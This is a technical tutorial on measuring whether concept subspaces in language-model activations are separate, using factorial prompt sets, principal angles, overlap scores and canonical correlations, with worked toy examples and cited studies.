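# Measuring whether concept subspaces in language-model activations are separate: principal angles, canonical correlations, leakage and cross-decoding

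## Concept subspaces and what it means for two of them to be separate

A concept subspace is the set of directions in which a language model's internal activations move when one concept in the text changes and the others stay the same. The concept might be the tense of a verb, the gender of the person in a biography, or the language of the prompt. Researchers estimate these subspaces to learn how a model represents text, to erase a concept (for example, removing gender from a biography's representation before a classifier predicts the profession), or to steer the model's output along one concept. In each case, it matters whether two concepts occupy separate parts of the activation space. "Separate" has at least four meanings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

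### From prompts to effect vectors

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer computes an update from that list and adds it to the list. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. Researchers often record the activation at the last token of the prompt, which represents each prompt as a point in $d$-dimensional space. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096.

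To find out how a concept moves that point, a researcher writes a factorial prompt set, in which every level of one concept occurs with every level of the others. For example, two tenses and two grammatical numbers give four combinations: "they walked", "she walked", "they walk" and "she walks". Each combination usually has many prompts with different wording. The set is balanced if every combination has the same number of prompts.

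The researcher then regresses the activations on the concept labels:

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ is the activation for the $k$-th prompt with level $i$ of concept A and level $j$ of concept B, and $\mu$ is the grand mean. The effect vector $\alpha_i$ is the average shift that goes with level $i$ of A, and $\beta_j$ is the same for level $j$ of B. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is what the combination adds beyond the sum of the two shifts, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the variation among prompts with the same combination. Each term is a vector with $d$ entries, so the model is equivalent to $d$ ordinary regressions, one per entry. In a balanced set, the least-squares estimate of $\alpha_i$ is the mean activation at level $i$ minus the grand mean.

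A concept with $L$ levels has $L$ effect vectors, which are the deviations of the level means from their average. These vectors sum to zero, so they span at most $L-1$ dimensions. A two-level concept gives a single line. Seven weekdays give at most six dimensions, and fewer if their means lie in a lower-dimensional space. For example, means that lie on a circle give only two. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fixes the dimension of a concept subspace in advance at the number of values minus one.

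*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) describes how to construct a concept subspace from the effect vectors. The vectors form the columns of a matrix $M$, which has the compact singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ have length one, are at right angles to each other and span the same space as the effect vectors, so they are an orthonormal basis for the concept subspace. The matrix $P = UU^\top$ projects onto this subspace. For any activation $x$, $Px$ is the part inside the subspace, $x - Px$ is the part outside it, and the short vector $U^\top x$ holds the activation's scores on the basis directions.

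The span depends on the directions of a concept's effects but not on their sizes. A concept with one large effect and one tiny one gets the same two-dimensional subspace as a concept with two equal effects in the same directions, even if the tiny effect is mostly noise.

### The mean, the main effects and the interaction

The split into $\mu$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It holds exactly for the averages of the combinations and does not assume that concepts simply add up. Demixed principal component analysis, a method from neuroscience, starts from a similar split. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the decomposition to prompts about months, weekdays and other cyclic concepts.

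Invented activations with three numbers each are enough to see how it works:

| | plural | singular | mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| past | (8, 3, 2) | (6, 1, 0) | (7, 2, 1) |
| present | (4, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 1) |
| mean | (6, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 1) | (5, 2, 1) |

The grand mean is (5, 2, 1). Subtracting it from the mean of the past prompts gives (2, 0, 0), the effect vector for "past". The effect vector for "present" is (−2, 0, 0). The same subtraction gives (1, 1, 0) for "plural" and (−1, −1, 0) for "singular". Adding the effects of "past" and "plural" to the grand mean gives (8, 3, 1), but the activation for "past plural" is (8, 3, 2). The difference, (0, 0, 1), is the interaction. It is also (0, 0, 1) for "present singular", and it is (0, 0, −1) for the other two combinations.

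The inner product of the tense term and the number term averages to zero over the four prompts, because the inner product of (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) is 2 and it enters twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. The average is zero for every pair of terms in any balanced set, because each level of one concept occurs equally often with each level of the other. The energies therefore add up to the mean squared distance of the four activations from the grand mean, which is 7, with 4 from tense, 2 from number and 1 from the interaction.

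The terms are uncorrelated because of how the researcher built the prompt list. This would be true of any model, so it isn't evidence that this one represents the two concepts separately. The effect vectors (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are at 45 degrees to each other, with a cosine of 0.71, and the average over the prompts would still have been zero if they had been identical. The decomposition doesn't establish whether the concept subspaces are orthogonal in activation space, which has to be tested empirically.

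An unbalanced prompt set can distort the estimated vectors. Suppose the set holds three "past plural" prompts for every "past singular" one, and three "present singular" prompts for every "present plural" one. Subtracting averages then gives (2.5, 0.5, 0) for "past", which is the true effect plus half the effect of "plural". The vector for "plural" likewise includes half the effect of "past" and becomes (2, 1, 0). The cosine between the two rises from 0.71 to 0.96 entirely because of the imbalance in the prompts. A regression with both labels as predictors corrects the error here, but a balanced set avoids it.

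The coding of the labels can also cause errors. Statistical software often picks a reference level and reports differences from it. In a regression without interactions, these differences span the same subspace as the effect vectors. With interactions, the tense coefficient is the effect of tense at the reference level of number. In the table, with "singular" as the reference, that coefficient is (4, 0, −2), whereas the tense difference averaged over singular and plural is (4, 0, 0). The −2 comes from the interaction, even though the software reports it as part of the tense effect.

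### Encoding directions and decoding directions

An effect vector is an encoding direction, meaning that activations move along it when the concept changes. A decoding direction is the vector of weights that best reads the concept out of an activation, such as the weights of a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as its input). The two directions generally differ because a good readout has to cancel noise as well as pick up the signal.

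Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished readout weights from encoding directions in brain recordings. Their simplest case has two measurement channels. The first carries the signal plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second carries only the distractor. The best readout subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The encoding direction is (1, 0) because the signal is present only in the first channel.

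Their slightly richer example has two classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and negatively correlated noise in the two channels. The optimal linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the channel whose mean does not differ between the classes. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone. The encoding and decoding directions are 63 degrees apart.

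The conversion between them is a formula. Let the columns of $W$ be decoding directions, let $\hat{s} = W^\top x$ be their outputs, and let $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ be the covariance matrices of the activations and of the outputs. Then the matching encoding directions are the columns of

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

For a single concept this reduces to $a \propto \Sigma_x w$. Conversely, a least-squares decoder has $w \propto \Sigma_x^{-1} a$. The inverse covariance shrinks the weights along directions in which activations vary a lot and enlarges them along directions in which activations vary little. The two directions $a$ and $w$ coincide only if $a$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$.

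The gap can be large in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether the model would answer correctly when a hidden state from its written-out reasoning was transplanted into a prompt that asks for the bare answer. After multiplication by the covariance matrix, the probe weights pointed almost exactly along the difference between the class means (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the raw weights and the multiplied weights was only 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The raw weights were also less stable across five versions of each probe, each trained on a different part of the data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the class-mean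 differences.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which studies reasoning and memorisation, reports an average cosine of 0.85 between probe weights and mean differences, which is still an angle of 32 degrees. In the earliest layers, the cosine is above 0.95. Both directions separated the two classes almost perfectly at every layer, so the probe probably had little noise to cancel.

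A researcher who reports an angle between two concepts has to say whether it compares encoding or decoding directions. The angle between encoding directions measures how closely the activation shifts align when each concept changes. The angle between decoding directions compares the weights of two decoders, and it depends on the noise those decoders had to cancel. The two angles can differ widely. In the toy table, the encoding directions are 45 degrees apart and the decoding directions are 135 degrees apart. The least-squares decoder for tense has weights (0.5, −0.5, 0). Applied to deviations from the grand mean, it returns +1 for both past prompts and −1 for both present ones, regardless of number. The decoder for number has weights (0, 1, 0), and its output is likewise unaffected by tense. Neither angle shows this independence, but the dot product of each concept's decoding direction with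 the other's encoding direction does, because it is zero in both cases.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real case of the same disagreement in Qwen3-235B. A single component accounted for 96.1% of the variation among the mean-difference vectors for six concepts, while the probe weights for those concepts were nearly orthogonal, with no absolute cosine above 0.15. The paper attributes the common component to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and concludes that the probes reveal structure the means would miss. That conclusion is fair for decoding, but unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be expected to have small cosines. If the shared signal really reflects modification as such, the problem is in the contrast, and using prompts modified to a similar extent at both levels of each concept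 should cancel most of that signal.

As with single directions, the subspace found for a concept depends on the estimator. Naowarat and colleagues compared estimators on representations from BERT, an older text model, of short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. One subspace came from the weights of a logistic regression, and the other from LEACE, a concept-erasure method that uses the covariance between activations and labels. A new classifier could read the concept as accurately from either subspace as from the full representation. Removing the LEACE subspace eliminated nearly all linearly readable information about the concept, but removing the logistic-regression subspace left a good deal of it.

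The two-class example of Haufe and colleagues suggests why. The difference between the class means is (3, 0). Projecting out the decoding direction (1, 2) leaves (2.4, −1.2), so another classifier can still tell the classes apart. A model's gender subspace is defined only relative to a particular estimator. In this report, "concept subspace" means the span of the effect vectors unless otherwise specified.

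### Four meanings of "separate"

Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be orthonormal bases of two concept subspaces. A claim that the subspaces are separate may mean any of these:

1. They are orthogonal. Every direction in one stands at right angles to every direction in the other, so $U_A^\top U_B = 0$. Nothing but the two subspaces enters into it.
2. Their readouts are uncorrelated. Over the prompts, the scores $U_A^\top x$ do not correlate with the scores $U_B^\top x$, so $U_A^\top \Sigma_x U_B = 0$. The result can change with the prompts even if the model and the subspaces stay fixed.
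3. The subspace of A holds no decodable information about B. This depends on which decoders one allows. Naowarat and colleagues call a version of it purity, and measure it as the error rate of a classifier for B that sees only the part of the activation inside A's subspace.
4. There is no interference. Changing the activation inside A's subspace leaves the model's behaviour on B as it was, which depends on everything the model computes afterwards. Naowarat and colleagues use the same word for something weaker, the error rate of a classifier for B after the removal of A's subspace. Their measure involves no intervention on the running model.

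Orthogonality and zero correlation are equivalent when activations vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, one can hold without the other. In the toy table, for example, the two decoders give uncorrelated outputs even though the angle between them is 135 degrees.

Orthogonal subspaces can also share information. Guerner and colleagues describe a plane whose vertical axis encodes a verb's number and whose horizontal axis encodes its lemma (the dictionary form). In their imagined corpus, 30% of the verbs are the plural "walk" and 70% are the singular "goes", so the lemma determines the number. The horizontal axis therefore carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, even though it is perpendicular to the axis that encodes number. To correct for this, they compute the information under an artificial distribution in which the two components vary independently. A balanced factorial set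 addresses the same problem by adding the missing prompts, which contain "walks" and "go".

Even when the data are balanced, an interaction between two concepts can leave information about one in the other's subspace. Suppose tense shifts activations by ±2 along one axis, number shifts them along a perpendicular axis, and their interaction adds or subtracts 1 along the tense axis. The positions on the tense axis are then 3 for past plural, 1 for past singular, −3 for present plural and −1 for present singular. The main effects are orthogonal and the readouts are uncorrelated, since plural and singular prompts both average zero on this axis. A linear decoder cannot separate plural from singular on this axis across the two tenses. But distance from zero identifies number without error, because it is 3 for plural prompts and 1 for singular ones.

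None of the other three properties rules out interference. Transformers rescale the activation by its overall size before the main computations of each layer, so adding a large vector within A's subspace can shrink the part that carries B, even if the two subspaces are exactly orthogonal. Conversely, an overlap between two subspaces does no harm if later layers don't use the shared direction on these prompts.

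### A worked pair in four dimensions

One small pair of subspaces is enough to try out the various measures by hand. In a space with the axes $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4$, let

$$A = \text{span}(e_1,\ e_2), \qquad B = \text{span}(0.5\,e_1 + 0.866\,e_3,\ e_4)$$

Each subspace has two dimensions, as it would for a concept with three levels. The number 0.866 is $\sqrt{3}/2$ rounded, which gives the tilted direction length one, so both sets of vectors are already orthonormal bases. Their inner products are

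$$U_A^\top U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction $e_1$ is at 60 degrees to the tilted direction in B, and the other three pairs of basis vectors are at right angles, so A and B are not orthogonal. They also have no direction in common, because together they span all four dimensions and so intersect only at the zero vector. The definition specifies only the subspaces, so any measure that needs effect sizes, a covariance matrix or a number of prompts requires further assumptions.

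## Principal angles and the overlap scores built from them

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. They depend only on the subspaces, so the four-dimensional pair A and B is enough to compute them.

### From the definition to a formula

To find the first angle, choose one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between the two is as small as possible. That angle is $\theta_1$, and the two vectors are the first pair of principal vectors. Then repeat the search, but only among the vectors of A at right angles to A's first principal vector and the vectors of B at right angles to B's. The search ends when the smaller subspace has no directions left. In symbols,

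$$\cos\theta_k = \max_{a \in A,\ b \in B} a^\top b \quad \text{with } \|a\| = \|b\| = 1,\ \ a \perp a_1,\dots,a_{k-1},\ \ b \perp b_1,\dots,b_{k-1}$$

A six-dimensional subspace and a two-dimensional one have two principal angles, each between 0 and 90 degrees. An angle of 0 means the subspaces share a direction, and they are orthogonal only if every angle is 90 degrees.

In the worked example, the closest unit vectors in A and B are $e_1$ and B's tilted direction, so the first principal angle is 60 degrees. The remaining directions, $e_2$ in A and $e_4$ in B, are perpendicular, so the second angle is 90 degrees.

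In practice, the cosines can be computed without a search. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, proved that they are the singular values of $U_A^\top U_B$, the matrix of inner products between the two orthonormal bases. This matrix has one row for each dimension of the first subspace and one column for each dimension of the second, so the computation takes little compute even if the activations have 4,096 entries. For the worked pair, the matrix is already diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 0.

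The singular values don't depend on the choice of basis, but the individual inner products do. Suppose a researcher describes A by $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ instead of $e_1$ and $e_2$. The plane is the same, but the matrix becomes

$$U_A^\top U_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.354 & 0 \\ 0.354 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entry has dropped from 0.5 to 0.354, while the singular values are still 0.5 and 0. A table of cosines between individual effect vectors can likewise miss an alignment that appears only in a combination of them. The bases have to be orthonormal, because if raw effect vectors replaced $U_A$ and $U_B$, the result would also depend on the vectors' lengths and the angles within each set.

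### Small angles and the arccosine

Software usually computes the angles by taking the arccosine of each singular value. This loses precision for small angles because the cosine is nearly flat around zero ($\cos\theta \approx 1 - \theta^2/2$), so a rounding error in the cosine becomes a much larger error in the angle. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 has an arccosine of 0.02 degrees, so this method can't return any angle between that and zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is 0.996, and its arccosine is 5 degrees.

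Björck and Golub avoid the problem by computing small angles from their sines. The sines are the singular values of $(I - P_A)U_B$, the part of B's basis that lies outside A. In *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product*, Knyazev and Argentati (2002) extended the computation of principal angles to other inner products.

A claim that two concepts are separate depends on angles near 90 degrees, which can be computed precisely from their cosines. Rounding error in the arccosine matters more when a researcher compares two estimates of the same concept subspace and expects angles near zero. Even then, converting to 64-bit numbers before the calculation usually gives enough precision.

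### Angles without shared prompts

Principal angles depend only on the subspaces, so a researcher can compare concepts estimated from different prompts. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) chose them for this reason in *Subspace Chronicles*. They trained linear probes for nine language tasks, each with its own dataset, on checkpoints of BERT-type models, and treated each probe's weights as a subspace, which this report calls a decoding subspace. Part-of-speech tagging and syntactic dependencies had highly similar subspaces, while the subspace for topic classification was more distinct.

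The same study also shows that a large angle can mislead. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared subspaces for the same task in different models. The angles were above 80 degrees when the models were trained from different random starting weights, and about 60 degrees when the models shared starting weights but saw slightly different data. Two models with unrelated starting weights need not use the same axes, so a direction in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Principal angles can be evidence about whether concepts are separate only if both subspaces come from the same layer of the same model.

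### Five ways to summarise the angles

Concepts with several levels produce several angles, and papers usually condense them into a single number. The choice of summary can reverse which of two pairs of subspaces looks more separate. In the table below, the first column of numbers is for the worked pair, and the other two are for invented pairs of planes. The first invented pair shares one direction and is perpendicular in the other (0 and 90 degrees). The second is tilted equally in both directions (45 and 45 degrees).

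| Summary | 60°, 90° | 0°, 90° | 45°, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mean cosine | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Mean squared cosine (overlap score) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Projection kernel | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Scaled Grassmann distance, in radians | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.79 |

The largest cosine measures how close the two subspaces come to sharing a direction. It is the right summary for someone who needs a guaranteed upper limit on overlap, since no unit vector in A has a longer projection onto B. But it depends only on the most closely aligned pair of directions, so two ten-dimensional subspaces that share one dimension get the same value as two identical subspaces.

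The mean squared cosine is the overlap score:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\cos^2\theta_k = \frac{1}{q}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{q}\,\text{tr}(P_A P_B)$$

Here $q$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The score is the average share of squared length that a random direction in the smaller subspace has inside the larger one. For the worked pair, this is 12.5%. The mean cosine has no comparable interpretation, and it gives weak alignments more weight because an angle with a cosine of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of cosines but only 0.01 to the sum of squared cosines.

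The projection kernel is the same sum of squares without the division by $q$. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) applies it to attention heads, the transformer components that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 small, each head reads and writes through 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. If two subspaces are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, the projection kernel equals the number of axes they share. Otherwise it isn't a count of shared dimensions. For the worked pair, it is 0.25 even though A and B share no direction.

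Yamagiwa and colleagues also list two variants from the literature, the square root of the projection kernel and the square root taken after dividing the kernel by the dimension. For the worked pair, these are 0.5 and 0.35. The same geometry can therefore have an "overlap" of 0.125, 0.25, 0.35 or 0.5, depending on the formula, so scores are hard to compare when the formula isn't given.

The Grassmann distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles, and it measures how far one subspace has to rotate to coincide with the other. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) divides it by $\sqrt{q}$, where $q$ is the number of angles, to give the root mean square of the angles. This ranges from 0 to $\pi/2$ (1.57), the value for orthogonal subspaces. Vielhaben et al. used it to compare concepts found by two clustering methods in an image classifier.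 One method gave concepts with 44 dimensions on average and a mean distance of 1.19 (68 degrees) between them, and the other gave 75 dimensions and 0.83 (48 degrees). They interpret the shorter distance as a sign of less distinct concepts, and images that strongly activated those concepts also looked broader and harder to tell apart. But the clustering method and the number of dimensions changed together, so we can't tell from the distances which one caused the difference.

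The last two columns of the table have the same overlap score but describe different pairs of planes. With angles of 0 and 90 degrees, A and B share one direction, and another direction in A is orthogonal to B. With two angles of 45 degrees, the planes share no direction, but every direction in A is partly aligned with B. The second pair is closer by mean cosine and Grassmann distance, while the first is closer by largest cosine. Reporting all the cosines avoids having to choose between these scores, and the list is short for most concepts.

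None of the five summaries accounts for how far activations move along each direction. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether weighting the directions matters by comparing the projection kernel with the composition score, an older measure for attention heads that emphasizes directions with large weights. Over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on which weights were compared. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, it fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of the fall is an artefact, because selecting pairs that score highly on at least one of two measures weakens the correlation between them. Still, the two measures rank different pairs as the most closely related, and a researcher would look at those pairs first.

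### When one subspace contains the other

Concepts rarely have the same number of levels. Suppose the line for a two-level concept, such as grammatical number, lies within a six-dimensional subspace for weekdays. The only principal angle is zero, so the largest cosine, the mean cosine, the overlap score and the projection kernel are all 1, and the Grassmann distance is 0, even though the subspaces differ.

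That result is correct for grammatical number, which has no direction of its own. It's misleading for weekdays, which have five directions free of number. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the dimension of each subspace in turn separates the two cases:

$$\frac{\text{tr}(P_A P_B)}{\dim A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{tr}(P_A P_B)}{\dim B}$$

The first is the average share of a random direction in A that falls inside B, and the second is the reverse. In the example, they are 1 for number and 1/6, or 0.17, for weekdays. The two values are equal when the subspaces have the same dimension, as in the worked pair. The overlap score is always the larger of the two, so it is 1 whenever one subspace contains the other. This makes it a cautious measure for claiming that two concepts are separate, but a score of 1 is not enough to show that they use the same subspace, since one may be only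 part of the other.

### The chosen rank changes the answer

Estimated effect vectors contain noise, so they almost never lie exactly in a space of fewer than $L-1$ dimensions, where $L$ is the number of levels. The analyst therefore has to choose how many directions to keep. Intel's *Computing principal angles between two subspaces* (2025), a recipe for a widely used numerical library, sets the dimensions with a threshold before computing any angles. A threshold meant only to catch rounding errors will keep all $L-1$ directions.

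Keeping too many directions can lower the overlap score of concepts that actually overlap. If weekdays and months lie on circles in the same plane, their overlap score at rank two is 1. With all 6 directions for weekdays and all 11 for months, the score is the sum of the squared cosines divided by 6. If the additional directions are noise, and those for weekdays are nearly perpendicular to those for months, the sum is still about 2 and the score drops to about 0.33, although the largest cosine remains 1.

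Extra directions can also create an overlap. Suppose the worked pair has a fifth axis, $e_5$, and both concepts also shift activations very slightly along it, perhaps because some levels of each concept make the prompt longer. At rank three, the cosines are 1, 0.5 and 0. The largest cosine has doubled, and the overlap score has risen from 0.125 to 0.42. Adding a direction to either subspace never reduces the largest cosine or the projection kernel, but it can raise or lower the overlap score.

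Setting the rank too low causes different errors. If A's strongest effect lies along $e_2$ and B's along $e_4$, the overlap score at rank one is 0. If A's lies along $e_1$ and B's along the tilted direction, it is 0.25. At rank two, the score is 0.125 in both cases.

Small effects also make the angles unstable. Björck and Golub show that the error in the angles grows with the condition number of the vectors that span each subspace, which is the ratio of their largest singular value to their smallest. With a ratio of 100, an error in the vectors of 0.1% relative to the largest singular value can change an angle by up to 8 degrees. Guerner and colleagues set the rank to the number of levels minus one, which leaves nothing to tune but keeps these weak directions. A cut-off at, say, 95% of the variance drops them, but the result then depends on the cut-off. The most informative option is to plot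 the overlap score against the number of retained directions. If the conclusion changes along the curve, the choice of rank needs to be justified.

### A case in which the right rank is known

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, had such an argument because they designed the training data. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by five independent random processes, or factors. At each step, three factors each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols became one of $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens, with nothing in the data to indicate that the tokens had parts.

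To predict well, a model has to track what the tokens so far imply about the current state of each process. Three numbers describe this for one process, but a normalisation fixes one of them, so two dimensions are enough. A model could store the five descriptions in separate orthogonal subspaces, which takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions, or store one description of the joint state of all five processes, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

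At the start of training, about 100 principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance) accounted for 95% of the activation variance. By the end, 11 did. The joint code would spread its variance unevenly, with 135 components holding 95% of it, so the fair comparison is with 135 rather than 242. Eleven is still far closer to 10 than to 135. The model in the main experiments had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint code, but Shai and colleagues found similar results in models with 480 dimensions, which had enough room for it.

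A low total dimension doesn't show that the factors are orthogonal, since ten dimensions could also hold five planes that aren't orthogonal to each other. To find a subspace for each factor, the researchers varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed, and subtracted the mean activation for each fixed setting. They then pooled the centered activations over many settings and took the leading principal components. Subtracting the mean within each setting removes the main effects of the other factors, as in a factorial design, but it keeps their interactions with the varied factor, which would cancel out in an average effect vector.

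Shai and colleagues first compared dimensions. To capture 95% of the variance, the five factors needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. They interpret the small gap as approximate but not exact orthogonality, because they hold that dimensions add up only if subspaces are orthogonal. In fact, dimensions add up whenever the subspaces have no direction in common. The two planes in the worked pair together span four dimensions, even though one of the angles between them is 60 degrees. The comparison of 14 with 12 is therefore good evidence that the factors don't share many directions, but it provides little evidence about moderate tilts.

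The overlap score is the better test, but its result here depended on the rank, meaning the number of principal components kept for each factor. The researchers computed the score for all ten pairs of factors at different ranks. In untrained models, the overlap was substantial at every rank. During training it dropped markedly for all ten pairs, but only in the first two components of each factor. A researcher who kept two components would therefore conclude that the factors are nearly orthogonal, but could conclude that they overlap after keeping many more.

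Choosing two components is well justified here because the theory specified that number in advance, the later components hold little variance, and activations projected onto the first two recover most of the predicted geometry for each factor. However, two of the factors needed four components to reach 95% of their variance. For tense or gender in a large language model, no theory provides the number, so the same curves would be much harder to interpret.

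The data were also unusually favourable to separation because the five processes were independent. Shai and colleagues tested a harder case by replacing some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes correlated, so separate subspaces lose predictive information. The models still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training, but with heavier noise they later used more dimensions. Subspaces that are separate at one stage of training may therefore not stay separate.

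### Accurate readout does not imply orthogonality

When factors depend on each other, nobody can vary one and hold the rest fixed, so Shai and colleagues propose a second way to find the subspaces. They regress the known descriptions of the factors on the activations and take the span of each factor's regression weights as that factor's subspace. They warn that an accurate regression does not by itself show that the subspaces are orthogonal, because overlapping subspaces can also support an accurate linear readout.

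The toy table for tense and number was such a case, since both had exact decoders even though their effect vectors were 45 degrees apart. In the worked pair, moving an activation by $b_1$ along B's tilted direction adds $0.5\,b_1$ to its first entry and $0.866\,b_1$ to its third. A decoder for A's coordinate along $e_1$ can therefore cancel B's contribution exactly by subtracting 0.577 times the third entry from the first.

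The same correction works at any angle above zero as long as there is no noise. The decoder's weight vector has length $1/\sin\theta$, which grows as the angle shrinks. It is 1.15 at 60 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees, so noise in the activations along that direction would come out about ten times larger at 5 degrees than at 60. An accurate readout from noisy activations is therefore evidence against very small angles, but it can't be used to distinguish 60 degrees from 90.

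## Canonical correlations and the choice of inner product

Principal angles treat every direction in activation space alike, but activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. Two concept subspaces can therefore be at right angles even though their scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. Canonical correlations measure how strongly those scores are related. They also show that angles depend on the choice of inner product (the rule that turns two vectors into a number), and the ordinary dot product is only one option.

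### From scores to correlations

Choose a direction $a$ in A and a direction $b$ in B so that the readouts $a^\top x$ and $b^\top x$ correlate as strongly as possible over the prompts. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a \in A,\ b \in B} \frac{a^\top \Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma b}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The rest of the definition is the same as for principal angles, but with $a^\top \Sigma b$ in place of $a^\top b$, so each later pair of readouts has to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of principal angles in the inner product defined by $\Sigma$. Knyazev and Argentati's extension covers this case.

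In practice, they are the singular values of

$$(U_A^\top \Sigma U_A)^{-1/2}\ U_A^\top \Sigma U_B\ (U_B^\top \Sigma U_B)^{-1/2}$$

The middle factor holds the covariances between A's scores and B's scores. The outer factors rescale each set of scores to unit variance and remove the correlations within the set. If activations vary equally in all directions, the expression reduces to $U_A^\top U_B$, whose singular values are the cosines of the principal angles.

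The two measures can diverge widely even in two dimensions. Suppose the two entries of an activation are uncorrelated and have variances 100 and 1, so $\Sigma = \text{diag}(100, 1)$. The directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ are orthogonal. Each readout has variance $(100 + 1)/2 = 50.5$ and their covariance is $(100 - 1)/2 = 49.5$, so they correlate at $99/101$, or about 0.98, because almost all the variance in both comes from the first entry. Conversely, the lines along $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$ are only 11 degrees apart, but their readouts are uncorrelated because $100 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 - 10 \cdot 10 = 0$.

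The canonical correlations of the four-dimensional worked pair, whose principal cosines are 0.5 and 0, are just as sensitive to the activation variances. If activations have a variance of 100 along $e_1$ and 1 along the other axes, the canonical correlations are 0.99 and 0. If the variance of 100 is along $e_3$ instead, they are 0.06 and 0.

### Too few prompts

With $n$ prompts, each readout gives a list of $n$ scores, which is a vector in an $n$-dimensional sample space. After centering each list (subtracting its mean), the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. The centered lists that A's directions can produce form one subspace of sample space, and those from B's directions form another. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the ordinary principal angles between these two subspaces.

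This picture explains why the method breaks down in small samples. Centered lists sum to zero, so they all lie in a space of $n - 1$ dimensions. If A's scores span $p$ dimensions, B's span $q$, and $p + q$ is larger than $n - 1$, the two subspaces share at least $p + q - (n - 1)$ dimensions. At least that many canonical correlations then equal 1, whatever the activations are. Weekdays span up to 6 dimensions and months up to 11. With those dimensions and only 12 prompts, all six correlations would be 1.

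The correlations are already too high before that point. If two sets of normally distributed scores are unrelated, their squared canonical correlations sum to $pq/(n-1)$ on average. For weekdays and months with 35 prompts, the squared correlations average 11/34, or about 0.32, even though nothing forces any of them to equal 1.

Concept subspaces have few enough dimensions that a few hundred prompts usually avoid the worst of this problem. Researchers first applied canonical correlations to neural networks to compare whole layers, which have many more dimensions. With 2,000 prompts and two layers of 4,096 dimensions each, every correlation is typically 1. SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces the dimension by discarding the directions in which each layer varies least. PWCCA, a variant by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), replaces the plain average of the correlations with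 a weighted one that favours directions accounting for more of the layer's activity.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that the small-sample problem affects every similarity measure whose value stays the same under all invertible linear maps, not just canonical correlations. If each layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and the activations are linearly independent, no such measure can tell two layers apart.

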